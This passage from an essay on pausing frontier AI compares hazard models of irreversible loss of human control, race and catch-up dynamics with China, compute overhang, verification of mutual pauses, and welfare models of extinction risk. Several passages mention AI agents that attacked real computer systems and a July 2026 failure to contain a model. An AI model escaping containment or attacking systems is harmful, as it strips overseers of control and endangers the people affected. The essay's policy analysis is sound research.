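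### State hazard and step hazard

Gan's paper of November 2026 brings safety research and speed into one calculation. It covers only the takeoff period in the AI Futures Project's example, and the only catastrophe in it is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard rate is the chance per month that this happens now, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

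- F is the capability of the best model. It rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end.
- h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of that capability in the world.
- k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is the speed at which capability grows. Their product is the step hazard, the danger of advancing to stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet.
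- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386.

The two hazards respond differently to speed. Suppose the current model carries a state hazard of 0.02 a month, and the advance to the next one adds a step hazard of 0.03 in total. If a company makes the advance in one month, the total hazard is 0.05. If it takes three months, the total is 3 × 0.02 + 0.03, or 0.09. Going slower raises the total because the world spends longer with a dangerous model and still takes the same step. If safety research had halved both hazards beforehand, the three-month advance would total 0.045, slightly less than the one-month advance without that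 research.

In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, limiting research compute as the AI Futures Project suggests raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that during a complete pause, the step hazard disappears, while the state hazard continues at the frozen level of capability but falls as knowledge grows.

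### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

The most important number in the calculation is safety productivity, or how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of later models. Nobody has measured it, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's two risk figures, 75% and 40%. He assumes that the lower-risk regime is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute. To bring the risk down to 40%, each month of that research would have to remove 8.3% of every later hazard, so a year would remove about 64%.

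The 8.3% comes from the AI Futures Project's opinion that a pause would work, so it can't be used as evidence for that opinion. If the group had written 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give about 3.6% a month. Gan acknowledges that his numbers are what the example's judgments imply.

The formula still helps separate the size of the danger from the effect of a pause. The table applies it to other levels of risk, showing by how many percentage points the same 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe if the hazard at every stage changes in proportion.

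| Risk at full speed | Safety research achieves nothing | Half the fitted productivity | Fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 10% | −0.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 25% | −0.4 | 8.8 | 14.9 |
| 75% | −0.7 | 17.8 | 35.0 |

Someone who puts the risk at 75% but expects nothing from safety research should think this pause slightly harmful, while someone who puts the risk at 5% and trusts the research should expect the pause to remove more than half of the danger. Two people who accept the fitted productivity can still differ by a factor of eleven in their estimates of what the pause achieves.

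### How productive safety research has to be

Gan next asks whether a regulator could promise both that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival country from catching up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The hazard would have to halve about 5.8 times to fall below the ceiling. If a company put all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. At the fitted productivity, each halving would then take 2.9 months, and all 5.8 would take 17.2 months.

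The takeoff can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so if safety research has less than 57% of the fitted productivity, it will not produce the knowledge in time and no policy can keep both promises. At the usual share of compute, safety research must remove at least about 4.8% of later hazard per month, so the 3.6% from the alternative example would not be enough.

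Even 0.57 is too favorable an estimate, because a company that spends all its compute on safety for 30 months never builds the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that also allows development.

### Learn first, then replay

Under his policy, the company puts all its compute into safety research for up to a year and does not advance its models. It then resumes the original path of development, delayed by the length of the pause.

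As compute grows, the later phase takes up a smaller share of it. In the scenario, the company's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Research that would have taken 50% of the company's compute at the start then takes 12.5%, which leaves 87.5% available for safety.

With a full year of learning, this policy fulfills both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 69% of the fitted value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any policy works. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The policy gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If productivity matches the fitted value, the same policy leaves a 2% risk.

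Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, however, so this policy is harsher than any of the proposed pauses.

A regulator who is confident of the fitted productivity of safety research can stay under the risk ceiling while giving up less service value. The plan that gives up the least has 7.5 months of learning, after which 21% of compute goes to research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. It loses 4.1% of service value over five years, but about half over the first two. The risk is again 8%, because this plan does just enough to stay under the ceiling. Being unsure how well safety research works raises the five-year loss from 4.1% to 13%.

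A milder pause, closer to the proposals in public debate, also removes most of the danger in the scenario. Customers keep their usual 45% of compute for the year, and the compute that would have gone to capability research goes to safety. At the fitted productivity, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. The monthly hazard still exceeds the ceiling near the end, so this version does not meet the first promise.

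These results depend on early lessons carrying over to much stronger models. If half of the safety knowledge stops applying by the end of takeoff, learning first and replaying would need productivity above the fitted value to keep both promises. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. He leaves out deliberate misuse and assumes that companies follow the rules.

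### When to pause

Gan's equations can also be used to test Amodei's view that later models are worth waiting for, at least within the takeoff period. Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety. Starting immediately is best if safety research is equally productive throughout. It is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, because waiting leaves more of the early danger unaddressed.

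Delaying the pause clearly helps only if half of the early knowledge also stops applying to later models. The best start is then about nine months into takeoff, and the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. So when the best moment is uncertain, starting somewhat too early reduces safety only a little, though customers wait longer for better models.

Starting a pause too late is worse. In the scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of takeoff, when capability rises fastest. From about month 16, pausing for an extra month with the usual amount of safety research adds more danger than it removes, because the existing model is already so dangerous.

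None of this contradicts what Amodei said about 2023, because the scenario starts at a much higher level of capability. If safety research on GPT-4 would have taught people almost nothing about today's agents, its productivity was close to zero, and a pause in 2023 would have removed almost no danger through research. The equations do not include the institutions that supporters of a pause hoped to build.

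### How to measure safety productivity

Better estimates would have to come from experiments on actual models. Researchers could record how often a model does something dangerous in a fixed set of tests, spend a stated number of months on safety work, and check for the same behavior with new tests kept out of training. They would then have to repeat the tests on the next, stronger model, because Gan's calculation depends on how much of the improvement carries over.

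OpenAI's hundredfold reduction after the July incident comes from a test of this kind, but it mostly shows the value of applying safeguards the company already had. The test covered one behavior in one set of tasks, and a model that behaves well in a familiar test may behave differently elsewhere. Turning such results into a monthly reduction in the chance of catastrophe would still require judgment, but the estimate would have more evidence behind it than the 75% and 40% used in a worked example.

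## Add the dangers that a pause itself creates

A delay can make things worse, as it did with the heaters in the damp warehouse. A pause could raise p₁, the probability of catastrophe with the pause, in several ways. Some matter mainly when one country pauses alone, while others get worse as more countries join.

### A less careful rival catches up

If the most careful developers stop and a careless one overtakes them, the world may face the same danger with less preparation. In the American debate, the rival people worry about is China. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in staying ahead, argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules.

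Most current estimates put the American lead over China at four to nine months. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at six to nine in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end, and mentions export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best models overall on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

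Estimates of the gap can vary depending on who measures it. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations). British and American government institutes then tested it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of their tests, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

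The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival six months behind would need about a year to catch up if the American frontier halted. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) explains why this is longer than the lead by dividing the rival's progress into its own research and what it copies from the leader.

Suppose the leading country is 60 points ahead and both countries gain 10 points a month, so the lead is six months. The follower gets 2 of its 10 points from its own research and 8 from copying the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to copy each month. By the time the gap is 30 points, copying adds only 4 points a month, and the follower needs about 12 months from the start of the pause to catch up.

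The year depends on China doing little effective research of its own. In Gan's scenario, China's research is only as productive as research done with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Wang estimates that China has about a seventh of America's compute. If its research were as productive as that share would allow, Gan's figures imply that it would catch up in around eight months. In another analysis, the AI Futures Project says America's lead is modest partly because its compute is spread over many companies, and warns that China could catch up by concentrating its own compute better.

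The leader can pause for longer without losing its lead if it makes copying harder. In Gan's scenario, the longest pause that preserves the lead is 12.0 months. Halving the rate of copying extends this to 15.2 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, extends it only to 13.4. Protecting model weights before a pause is therefore very valuable.

### Unused chips speed up what follows

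Chip factories would keep running during a pause, so unused computing capacity would build up. This compute overhang would allow a sudden jump in capability after the pause. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a year's growth in compute doubles the speed of research. A 12-month pause at the start shortens the takeoff itself from 18 months to about 11, so the pause delays its end by only about five months.

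Gan finds that this pause lowers the danger even if nobody learns anything from it. Waiting with the first, fairly weak model adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but companies then spend less time with each of the stronger models, which removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. If compute had stayed constant during the pause, the probability would have risen by 0.7 points. A pause that teaches nothing raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8, because by then everyone is waiting with a model that is too dangerous.

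The result depends on the assumption that advancing from one level of capability to the next is equally dangerous at any speed. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) that the same advance may be more dangerous when it happens faster. If making it twice as fast doubles its danger, Gan's equations imply that the early pause raises the probability of catastrophe by almost three percentage points, to about 78%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so the overhang could reduce or increase the risk.

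Cheaper chips also let more organizations build dangerous systems. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, worries that small laboratories may have no safety team and that coordination gets harder as the number of developers grows. Some experts have a similar worry about delaying digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about a moratorium until 2040 on creating them. Opinions were mixed but slightly favorable, and some objected that the first digital minds would then arrive when more was at stake.

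A regulator can limit the overhang by making companies resume at their old pace, as in Gan's plan to learn first and then replay. The rules would have to stay in force after the pause, when the pressure to catch up will be strongest.

### Other dangers continue

AI that people can control might prevent other disasters, such as pandemics, so delaying it leaves the world exposed to them for longer. McAleese compares these dangers with the benefit of extra alignment research, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*.

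Dangers that already exist add little to the risk of a pause. Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, and the same chance from climate change. Together with other environmental damage and natural risks, these dangers add about 0.003 percentage points of risk for each year of a pause. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times as much.

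New technologies are a larger concern. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Adding his estimates for other technologies, including unforeseen ones, brings the total to about 8%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, only a twelfth of the reduction in risk that McAleese expects from a year of alignment research.

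But the one-point figure is a guess. McAleese assumes that AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that researchers would need 50 years of steady progress to solve alignment, so each year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point. If research is less than a twelfth as productive as this, a year's delay does more harm than good on these numbers. The comparison also favors fast development by assuming that aligned AI would quickly remove the other dangers, although stronger models could also help somebody engineer a pandemic.

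Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally for speed. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The argument is weaker if speed itself causes the danger, as it may in a takeoff.

### Safety researchers have to use weaker models

In September 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research depends on testing ideas on real models, and that a pause would make this research worse by restricting it to GPT-4 or weaker systems. She also expected a pause to lead to a faster takeoff and to push research into countries with looser rules.

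Some people who favor slowing down, including Amodei, agree with her point about research. McAleese expects alignment work to become more relevant as researchers get closer to the systems they need to align. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is more valuable late in the takeoff, partly because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance.

A temporary pause, however, only postpones access to stronger models. Researchers get extra months with the current model and can still study the later ones when they arrive. Belrose's objection becomes serious if the overhang then shortens their time with those later models. In Gan's scenario, the more dangerous second half of the rise in capability takes about 2.9 months at full speed, but would take about 2.1 months after a 12-month pause at the start. Researchers would gain a year with the weakest model but lose more than a quarter of their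 time with the most informative ones.

Resuming at the old pace would avoid that loss. A pause in 2026 would also give researchers a year to work with agents that have already attacked real computer systems, so the objection is much weaker than it was in 2023.

### A pause that never ends, or that someone abuses

Governments sometimes end a pause once they have new rules. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017 after writing a procedure for reviewing such experiments. Temporary restrictions can also last for decades. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force 50 years later.

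We can't estimate from two examples how likely an AI pause is to become permanent, but we can still include the possibility in the comparison. Suppose a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by three percentage points and has a 2% chance of never ending. If never building stronger AI is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the risk of permanence cancels 0.2 of those three points. If it is equally bad, the risk cancels two points. A firm end date lowers this risk, but the pause may then end before anyone has made AI safe.

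A pause also needs more enforcement the longer it lasts. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above one limit and allows runs below a lower limit without approval. If training methods keep improving at the rate they use, then after about 4.2 years the largest run that needs no approval would achieve what a run at the ban limit achieves today. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller computers, unless the treaty's restrictions on research had slowed the improvement.

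Whoever enforces a pause could use it against opponents. The AI Futures Project considers its cap on risk especially easy to abuse, because assessments of risk are subjective. A limit on compute, by contrast, applies to every frontier company equally, so a government can't use it to punish one that it dislikes. The US government already has considerable power over individual companies, as it showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. The winner of an AI race may also end up with a great deal of power that nobody can check.

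### When both countries stop

An agreement would reduce the danger from a rival. But one expert thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). IFP recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

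*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how much a mutual pause could achieve. For the leader, Gan keeps the 18-month takeoff and 75% risk of his main scenario. He also assumes the following:

- The follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. Its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.
- Compute doubles every six months in both countries, including during a pause.
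- Both countries keep their promises and continue safety research during a mutual pause.
- The danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because that country can then stop the other's dangerous AI.

The last assumption matters so much that the table also gives the results without it.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | If both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
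| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader alone limits research to 5% of compute and spends 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 79% |

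The 29% risk is for the leader's best solo pause, which is the longest it can take without losing the lead. A mutual pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers the risk to 6.7%. But if the follower's takeoff continues after the leader's ends, the risk after the same pause is 79%. Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from assuming that the winner makes the loser's AI harmless. With a slower, 36-month takeoff, the risk is 26% after the mutual pause and 49% after the leader's best solo pause.

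The risk ceiling does badly because it slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous. Without a rival, it lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but with a rival racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 97%, because the follower reaches the same dangerous level without slowing down. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's preferred option if China does not join.

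### How long an agreement could last

Each country might still cheat. Gan gives each one a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other pauses, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses.

Monitoring can deter cheating even if it usually fails to catch it in time. Suppose inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, and the other country resumes the race if they do. The expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

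As chips accumulate during a pause, however, cheating has to be detected sooner. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of honest compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Faster detection costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the cost reaches that limit at month 18.9 and cooperation ends. Halving the price of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. If both countries also verifiably do the same safety research, cooperation can last until month 25.5.

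If a pause has a firm end at 24 months, a follower that starts cheating in about month 17 or later could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. But if the leader needs a month to get its research going again after an alarm, cooperation fails at month 14.8, before this advantage begins.

Gan's payoffs are illustrative and imply milder risks than his takeoff scenario. With the scenario's risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart deters no one.

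### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments would want such an agreement if they judged loss of control harmful enough. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

In one model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Both get −C if the winner loses control of its AI, which happens 15% of the time if the winner raced and never if it paused. In an example with two equal rivals, W is 1, so the loser gets nothing if the winner keeps control. With moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a country that races against a pausing rival wins 68% of the time.

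If losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), racing against a pausing rival has a payoff of 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.48. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| One country's payoff when C = 1 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| It races | 0.48 | 0.28 |

When C is between about 0.76 and 2.16, each country does best by copying its rival. A mutual pause and a race are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone, and the two need to trust each other to pause together. Below that range, racing is better whatever the rival does, and above it, pausing is.

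These thresholds look low for a disaster that could include human extinction. They rise to about 1.6 and 8.9 if countries are surer of what it takes to win. They also depend on who is ahead. If the leader would win 75% of the time when both countries make the same choice, it prefers a mutual pause at any positive C. The country behind then joins only if C is above about 1.6, so it may be the obstacle to a pause.

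The model overstates the value of pausing in one respect, because it assumes that a country that pauses can still win and never loses control of its AI. It is really comparing careful development with careless development, and a moratorium that nobody knew how to end safely would be worth less than careful development.

Roussel and colleagues respond to the American Enterprise Institute, which objected that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and cited Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion. That is a good argument against stopping alone in a close race, but it does not rule out a mutual pause. Alibaba's investment is also spread over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone, as Kyle Chan told a House committee in April.

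Governments' actions depend on how much harm they believe a loss of control would cause. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived harm is rising, and cite opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

### A checklist for three kinds of pause

| Danger | One company stops | One country stops | All countries stop |
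|---|---|---|---|
| A less careful rival catches up | Yes, probably within months | Yes, after roughly 8 to 12 months | Only by cheating, which gets faster as chips accumulate |
| Compute overhang | Small, since others keep advancing | Yes, unless rules limit the restart | Yes, and companies everywhere may restart at once |
| Other dangers continue for longer | Hardly | Partly, since other countries keep developing AI | Yes |
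| Safety research has only weaker models | At that company | In that country | Everywhere |
| The pause becomes permanent | Unlikely, since customers would leave | Possible, but foreign progress creates pressure to restart | Most likely here, with no open rival to force a restart |
| Enforcement concentrates power | No, but competitors gain influence | Yes, in the national government | Yes, in the inspectors and the governments behind them |

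## Decide how lives, growth and future people count

Economists and philosophers have calculated the highest risk of human extinction worth taking to get superintelligent AI. The limit is 97% in a calculation that counts years of life and 0.28% in one that counts what people can consume. Each limit depends on a view of what matters and is not an estimate of the actual danger. Both calculations compare building the AI now with never building it, so neither shows whether a pause would be worthwhile.

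### Years of life

The 97% comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

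(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The 97% limit depends heavily on a cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

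Discounting lowers the limit too. Some people care less about what happens far in the future, and economists represent this by valuing each year a fixed percentage less than the year before. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work lowers the risk of a launch by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

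r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁,

where p is the current risk and r is the rate at which it is falling. The left side is the risk that a year of waiting removes. The right side is the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small correction for the time people live while they wait.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 1% of its current level each year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk but gives the average person a 1.25% chance of missing a successful launch, so launching immediately is best. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years, and at 90% it is only 1.7, because most of the danger is soon gone. Very slow and very fast safety progress therefore both favor an earlier launch. Launching immediately would be a mistake in three of these four cases, even though 50%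 is far below the 97% limit.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, based on a remaining life expectancy of 40 years and no effect of age. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, the 3.9-year wait becomes about 5.5 years.

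The best launch date also varies from person to person. If launching now carries a 50% risk, and that risk falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. The old and the sick have the least time left, so prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, should favor an earlier launch. Someone who thinks life beyond about seventy adds little should favor a later one. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem worth little now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

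His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can test the system itself and use it in their work. Developers should base the length of the pause on test results, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

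This advice assumes that developers can contain a finished system while they study it, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. If they can't, the most informative time to pause may also be the most dangerous. Bostrom allows for the possibility that the world becomes more dangerous at that stage, and finds that the best pause would then be shorter.

### Growth in consumption

AI might make people much richer without making them live longer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose final version came out in 2024, asks how long society should run a dangerous AI for the sake of growth. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that it kills everyone. After T years, the chance of having survived is e^(−δT) and consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Expected welfare is proportional to

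e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consuming c.

Another year with the AI adds g × c × u′(c) to each survivor's utility and costs δ × u(c) in expectation. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

δ × v(c) = g, with v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

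With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the AI should run until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises by one each time the natural logarithm of consumption rises by one. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

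Economists use a number γ, the curvature of utility, to describe how quickly these returns diminish. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1, and a higher γ means extra consumption loses its value faster.

| Curvature γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years with the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

At a curvature of 2, utility has a ceiling. If today's life has a value of 6, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, which is a poor reason to risk losing it. The advice also changes if the AI is slightly more dangerous. At a yearly risk of 2%, society should stop as soon as v reaches 10/2, or 5, and v is already 6, so nobody should start the AI at any of these curvatures. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

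In his second model, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts the AI, which then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk falls from 35% at a curvature just above 1 to 4.9% at 2 and 1.9% at 3. If the AI also halves everyone's yearly chance of dying, these limits rise to 57%, 29% and 26.5%. Someone with plenty of money may care little about having more, but would still want to live longer. This difference explains much of the gap between Bostrom's 97% and the low limits in models of growth.

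Jones's model leaves out the chance to make AI safer by waiting, though he notes that this chance may make waiting the best choice. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses and investment in safety. With the corrected code from August 2025, some pause is optimal under some of the assumptions.

### Where the 0.28% comes from

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models an AI that takes over society's most important decisions. If its goals match human interests, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. If they don't, everyone dies immediately. With a utility curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner acting for humanity should accept at most a 0.28% chance that everyone dies. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1) and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

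Curvature can't fully explain the difference, because Jones still accepts 4.9% at a curvature of 2. The papers also start from very different values of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. For an American, that would be about $17 million, compared with the usual value of $250,000.

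Repeating their calculation with a year of life worth six years of consumption gives much higher limits.

| Curvature | Limit in the paper | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

So the 0.28% is a weak basis for policy. But the limits are still lower at higher curvature in both columns, and Growiec and Prettner cite several studies to support a curvature above 1. Those studies are about how individuals handle money and risk, which may not show how humanity should treat extinction.

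The paper also covers dangers that arrive later. For example, the AI might cause environmental damage that it fails to recognize, with the danger rising for as long as consumption does. With a curvature of 1.5, the planner should then reject the AI unless the link between danger and consumption is numerically indistinguishable from zero. If the danger instead levels off, the planner can accept up to about 0.009% a year.

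Even with logarithmic utility, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in seven years, so even after this sacrifice people would soon be as rich as they are now. On the same assumptions, it would be worth delaying the fast growth by about eight years to remove the 10% risk. Against a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, society should still be willing to pay 25% of consumption.

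Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They are probably right, but these percentages are the most that society should pay to remove the risk completely, which nobody can do. A sensible budget also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### People who do not exist yet

On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well. Extinction is then far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also prevents all later lives. Delay matters much less. If humanity could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would take up a hundred-millionth of its future. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

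Delay is still risky on this view, because something else might destroy humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that danger against the risk of launching AI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the AI risk faster than the other dangers accumulate. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warns that it would be rational for people who care only about their own survival to accept even more risk.

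The two views can give very different launch dates. Toby Ord's estimates for dangers to humanity other than AI add up to about 0.08% a year, while Bostrom puts the average person's chance of dying at 2.5% a year. The table starts from a 50% risk of AI killing everyone. It assumes that a successful launch would end the other dangers, and its last two columns consider only whether humanity survives.

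| Yearly fall in the AI risk | Best wait for existing people | Risk at launch | Best wait for humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 190 years | 7% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 40 years | 0.8% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 8.8 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 3.2 years | 0.03% |

The pause lengths supported by the two views differ enormously if safety progress is slow, but by only a year and a half if it is fast. Even with fast progress, both views would support a pause much longer than six months if the risk really started at 50%.

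Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year and living people would give up a tenth of their remaining life expectancy for the sake of later generations. Even this fairly small concern for the future means they should wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch by about two thirds, from 19% to 6%.

Supporters of the person-affecting view point out that nobody suffers from never having been born, while millions of real people die each year. But taken strictly, the view gives us almost no reason to leave a habitable planet for the people living in 200 years. Today's policies influence who meets whom and which children they have, so most of those future people would never have been born under different policies.

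The impersonal view has the opposite problem, because huge guesses about the number of future people can outweigh everything else. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. His claim assumes at least 10¹⁶ future lives, over a million times the number of people alive now. Anyone who took the claim literally could justify terrible sacrifices for a tiny and unmeasurable reduction in risk.

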